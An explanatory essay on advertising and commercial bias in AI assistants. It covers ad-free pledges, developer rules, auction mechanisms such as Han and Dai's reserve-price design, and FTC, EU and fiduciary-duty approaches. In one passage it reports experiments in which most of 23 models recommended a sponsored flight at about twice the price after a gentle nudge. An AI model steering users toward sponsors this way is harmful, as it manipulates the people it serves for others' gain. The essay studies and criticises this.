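Little would stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to keep Claude ad-free. If it secretly took money for recommendations while calling Claude ad-free, it would be deceiving its customers, and investors can sue over false statements in a listing document. But a company avoids both problems if it openly announces a new policy, as OpenAI did when it began selling ads. Anthropic's best reason to keep its promise is that it would otherwise lose customers who chose Claude because it had no ads. The promise would be harder to drop if it were written into those customers' contracts instead of posted on a website.

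An ad-free assistant can still pick up a commercial slant from the web pages it reads, and other companies can build shopping assistants on the same model. Nobody seems to have measured whether Claude's ordinary recommendations are less slanted than those of assistants with ads. A simple comparison with ChatGPT wouldn't isolate the effect of ads, since the two models differ in many other ways.

ChatGPT's free option without ads lacks some features, such as image generation. When users reach its message limit, OpenAI may show them a banner that offers a paid plan or turning ads back on. The option gives users a real choice, but it protects them only from seeing ads. If OpenAI trained a shared model to sell more, users without ads would get the same slanted answers.

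### Rules written for the model

Developers also write down how their models should behave. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue for the company as a goal or steer users toward the models' own agenda. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic let operators restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn Claude against its users. Anthropic also ruled out manipulation, such as creating false urgency.

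The difficult cases come from operators with ordinary commercial aims. A bookshop can reasonably want its assistant to recommend the shop's own books. But at some point, promoting a product starts to harm the customer, and a model has to identify that point.

In experiments, models have often favored sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a flight experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 models tested recommended a sponsored ticket at about twice the price after a gentle nudge. All five models in the ebook experiment also promoted the sponsor, but under much stronger instructions, so the flight result is more worrying. Users can counter this to some extent by asking for a comparison table, which defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

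These tests cover older models, and newer ones may follow their developers' rules more closely. But even a model that followed those rules perfectly wouldn't solve the whole problem. If an operator removes the cheapest flight before the model sees the list, the model can honestly recommend the best remaining flight, and the user still won't hear about the cheapest one from it.

### Auctions that turn ads away

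OpenAI tells advertisers that its auction aims to "maximize both advertiser and user value". In ChatGPT, ads compete with each other for a space below the answer. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes an auction in which ads must also compete with the answer.

In their system, a model writes each passage from one of several sources. One source is unsponsored, such as a Wikipedia page, and the others are ads. Each source has a relevance weight, and the weights add up to 1. An ad is worth including only if its relevance multiplied by what a click is worth to the advertiser at least matches the value of the unsponsored source. This gives each advertiser a reserve price, the lowest bid the auction will accept:

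reserve price for ad i = f(q₀) / qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the ad's relevance, q₀ is the relevance of the unsponsored source, and f(q₀) is the value the system assigns to that source. Because f(q₀) rises with q₀, entering is more expensive for advertisers when the unsponsored source is more relevant.

Suppose someone asks for help with a trip to Lisbon, and f(q₀) comes to $1.60:

| Source | Relevance | Bid per click | Reserve price | Result |
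|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored travel guide | 0.64 | none | none | Always eligible |
| Hotel | 0.32 | $6 | $1.60 / 0.32 = $5 | Admitted |
| Luggage maker | 0.04 | $10 | $1.60 / 0.04 = $40 | Excluded |

The system then chooses between the guide and the hotel. It rescales their relevance weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.667 for the guide and 0.333 for the hotel, and calculates:

chance of choosing a source = q × exp(s/λ) / the sum of q × exp(s/λ) over all admitted sources

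The hotel's s is its rescaled relevance times its bid, or 0.333 × $6 = 2. The guide's s is $1.60 / 0.96 = 1.67. The operator sets λ, and a higher λ gives relevance more weight relative to bids. With λ at 1, the hotel has a 41% chance of supplying the next passage, compared with 33% on relevance alone. If it doubled its bid to $12, its chance would rise to 84%. With λ at 10, the $12 bid would give it only a 39% chance.

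In experiments, Han and Dai's auctions earned more per ad than an earlier design and kept answers closer to the ad-free versions. Under the payment rules, advertisers also do best by bidding what a click is worth to them.

But the reserve price protects total value, which includes the advertiser's gain. If the luggage maker bid $41, the auction would admit its ad, even though the ad would be no more relevant to the traveller. The operator also chooses f and λ, so it can lower the barrier whenever it needs more revenue.

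A deeper problem is that the measures of quality can miss subtle steering. Han and Dai measure how close an answer's meaning is to that of the answer without ads. This should catch an ad for luggage in the middle of a paragraph about museums. It would be much worse at catching an answer that recommends a $600 flight instead of an equivalent $300 one, because only the airline and the price have changed. Ai and colleagues asked people which version of an answer kept its content more useful and which felt less manipulative. This lets people mark down a clumsy ad, but not steering they haven't noticed.

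Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, avoid part of this problem by adding ads only after a model has written its answer. The system inserts marked ads between passages and keeps every original sentence in order. Advertisers submit the wording in advance, so the operator can check it and the model can't invent claims. They bid on broad categories such as hotels and never see the conversation.

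In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible places for an ad, this auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. A language model judged how well each type of ad fitted the surrounding text, and its scores correlated at about 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people. The scores don't measure the quality of what is advertised, such as whether a hotel is any good. Users may also dislike the format. In a survey Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, two of 48 people found ads in a model's responses acceptable, and 31 found them unacceptable.

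### What the law covers

Since 2015, US Federal Trade Commission policy has treated an ad as deceptive if people can't recognise it as an ad and are misled into thinking it is independent or impartial, as Xu and colleagues note. An unlabelled paid mention in an assistant's answer would probably violate this policy.

An operator could comply by adding a label, but in the ebook experiment, more than half of the readers still chose a sponsored book when they had a label and a warning. The policy is also harder to apply when an operator trains its model on sales, because no single sentence is the ad. A state that tried to restrict such persuasion just because it works could conflict with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

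After OpenAI announced its ad test, Senator Markey wrote to the company to ask how it would protect users from manipulation and exploitation. He noted that only weeks earlier OpenAI had denied testing ads. His letter put OpenAI's promises on the public record, but it doesn't oblige the company to change its product.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Manipulating a patient into taking the wrong drug might meet that test, but manipulating someone into overpaying for a suitcase probably wouldn't, even if it happened to millions of people.

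The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads at minors on the basis of profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok in which six automated accounts posed as adults and minors with different interests and saw 7,095 videos in ten days. The researchers measured profiling as the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, minus the share that matched that same interest for accounts of the same age with other interests.

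The adult interested in fitness saw 301 formal ads, and the minor with the same interest saw none. For gaming, the adult saw 207 and the minor saw 7. The few formal ads minors saw were mostly unrelated to their interests. The law seems to have worked for formal ads, but TikTok also showed minors promotional videos that weren't formal ads. Counting those videos, the ads minors saw were poorly disclosed and closely matched to their interests.

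Six accounts are too few to give precise rates, and the audit can't show that the law pushed advertisers into less formal channels. It does show that a platform can do well on the ads that are easiest to count while commercial influence continues elsewhere. Regulators could likewise miss commercial influence in assistants if they inspected only the labelled box below the answer.

### Loyalty and public money

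Lawmakers could also impose a fiduciary duty of loyalty on operators. It could then be enough to show that an operator let its own income affect the advice, whereas the rules on deceptive advertising require a regulator to identify something misleading. An operator that gave sales any weight in its model's training score might break the duty even if every answer was accurate.

Doctors already have a professional duty to put patients first, yet lunches from drug companies still affect their prescribing, which is a reason for caution about relying on a similar duty for AI companies. Such a duty might work better for AI companies in one respect, because a court could order a company to produce the file that records the commercial weight in a training score, whereas a doctor can't identify which prescription a lunch changed.

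A government or charity could also pay for an assistant that has nothing to sell. The success of academic detailing is the best reason to expect this to help, though detailing relied on personal visits. Public funders also have their own interests. A health service, for example, might want its assistant to favour cheap drugs even for patients who need something else.

People might not use a public assistant much if ChatGPT were better or more familiar. But a public assistant could still help without replacing ChatGPT, just as a little independent evidence would have helped the doctor who relied on the drug company's blurred test. For example, a shopper could ask the public assistant for a second opinion before an expensive purchase.
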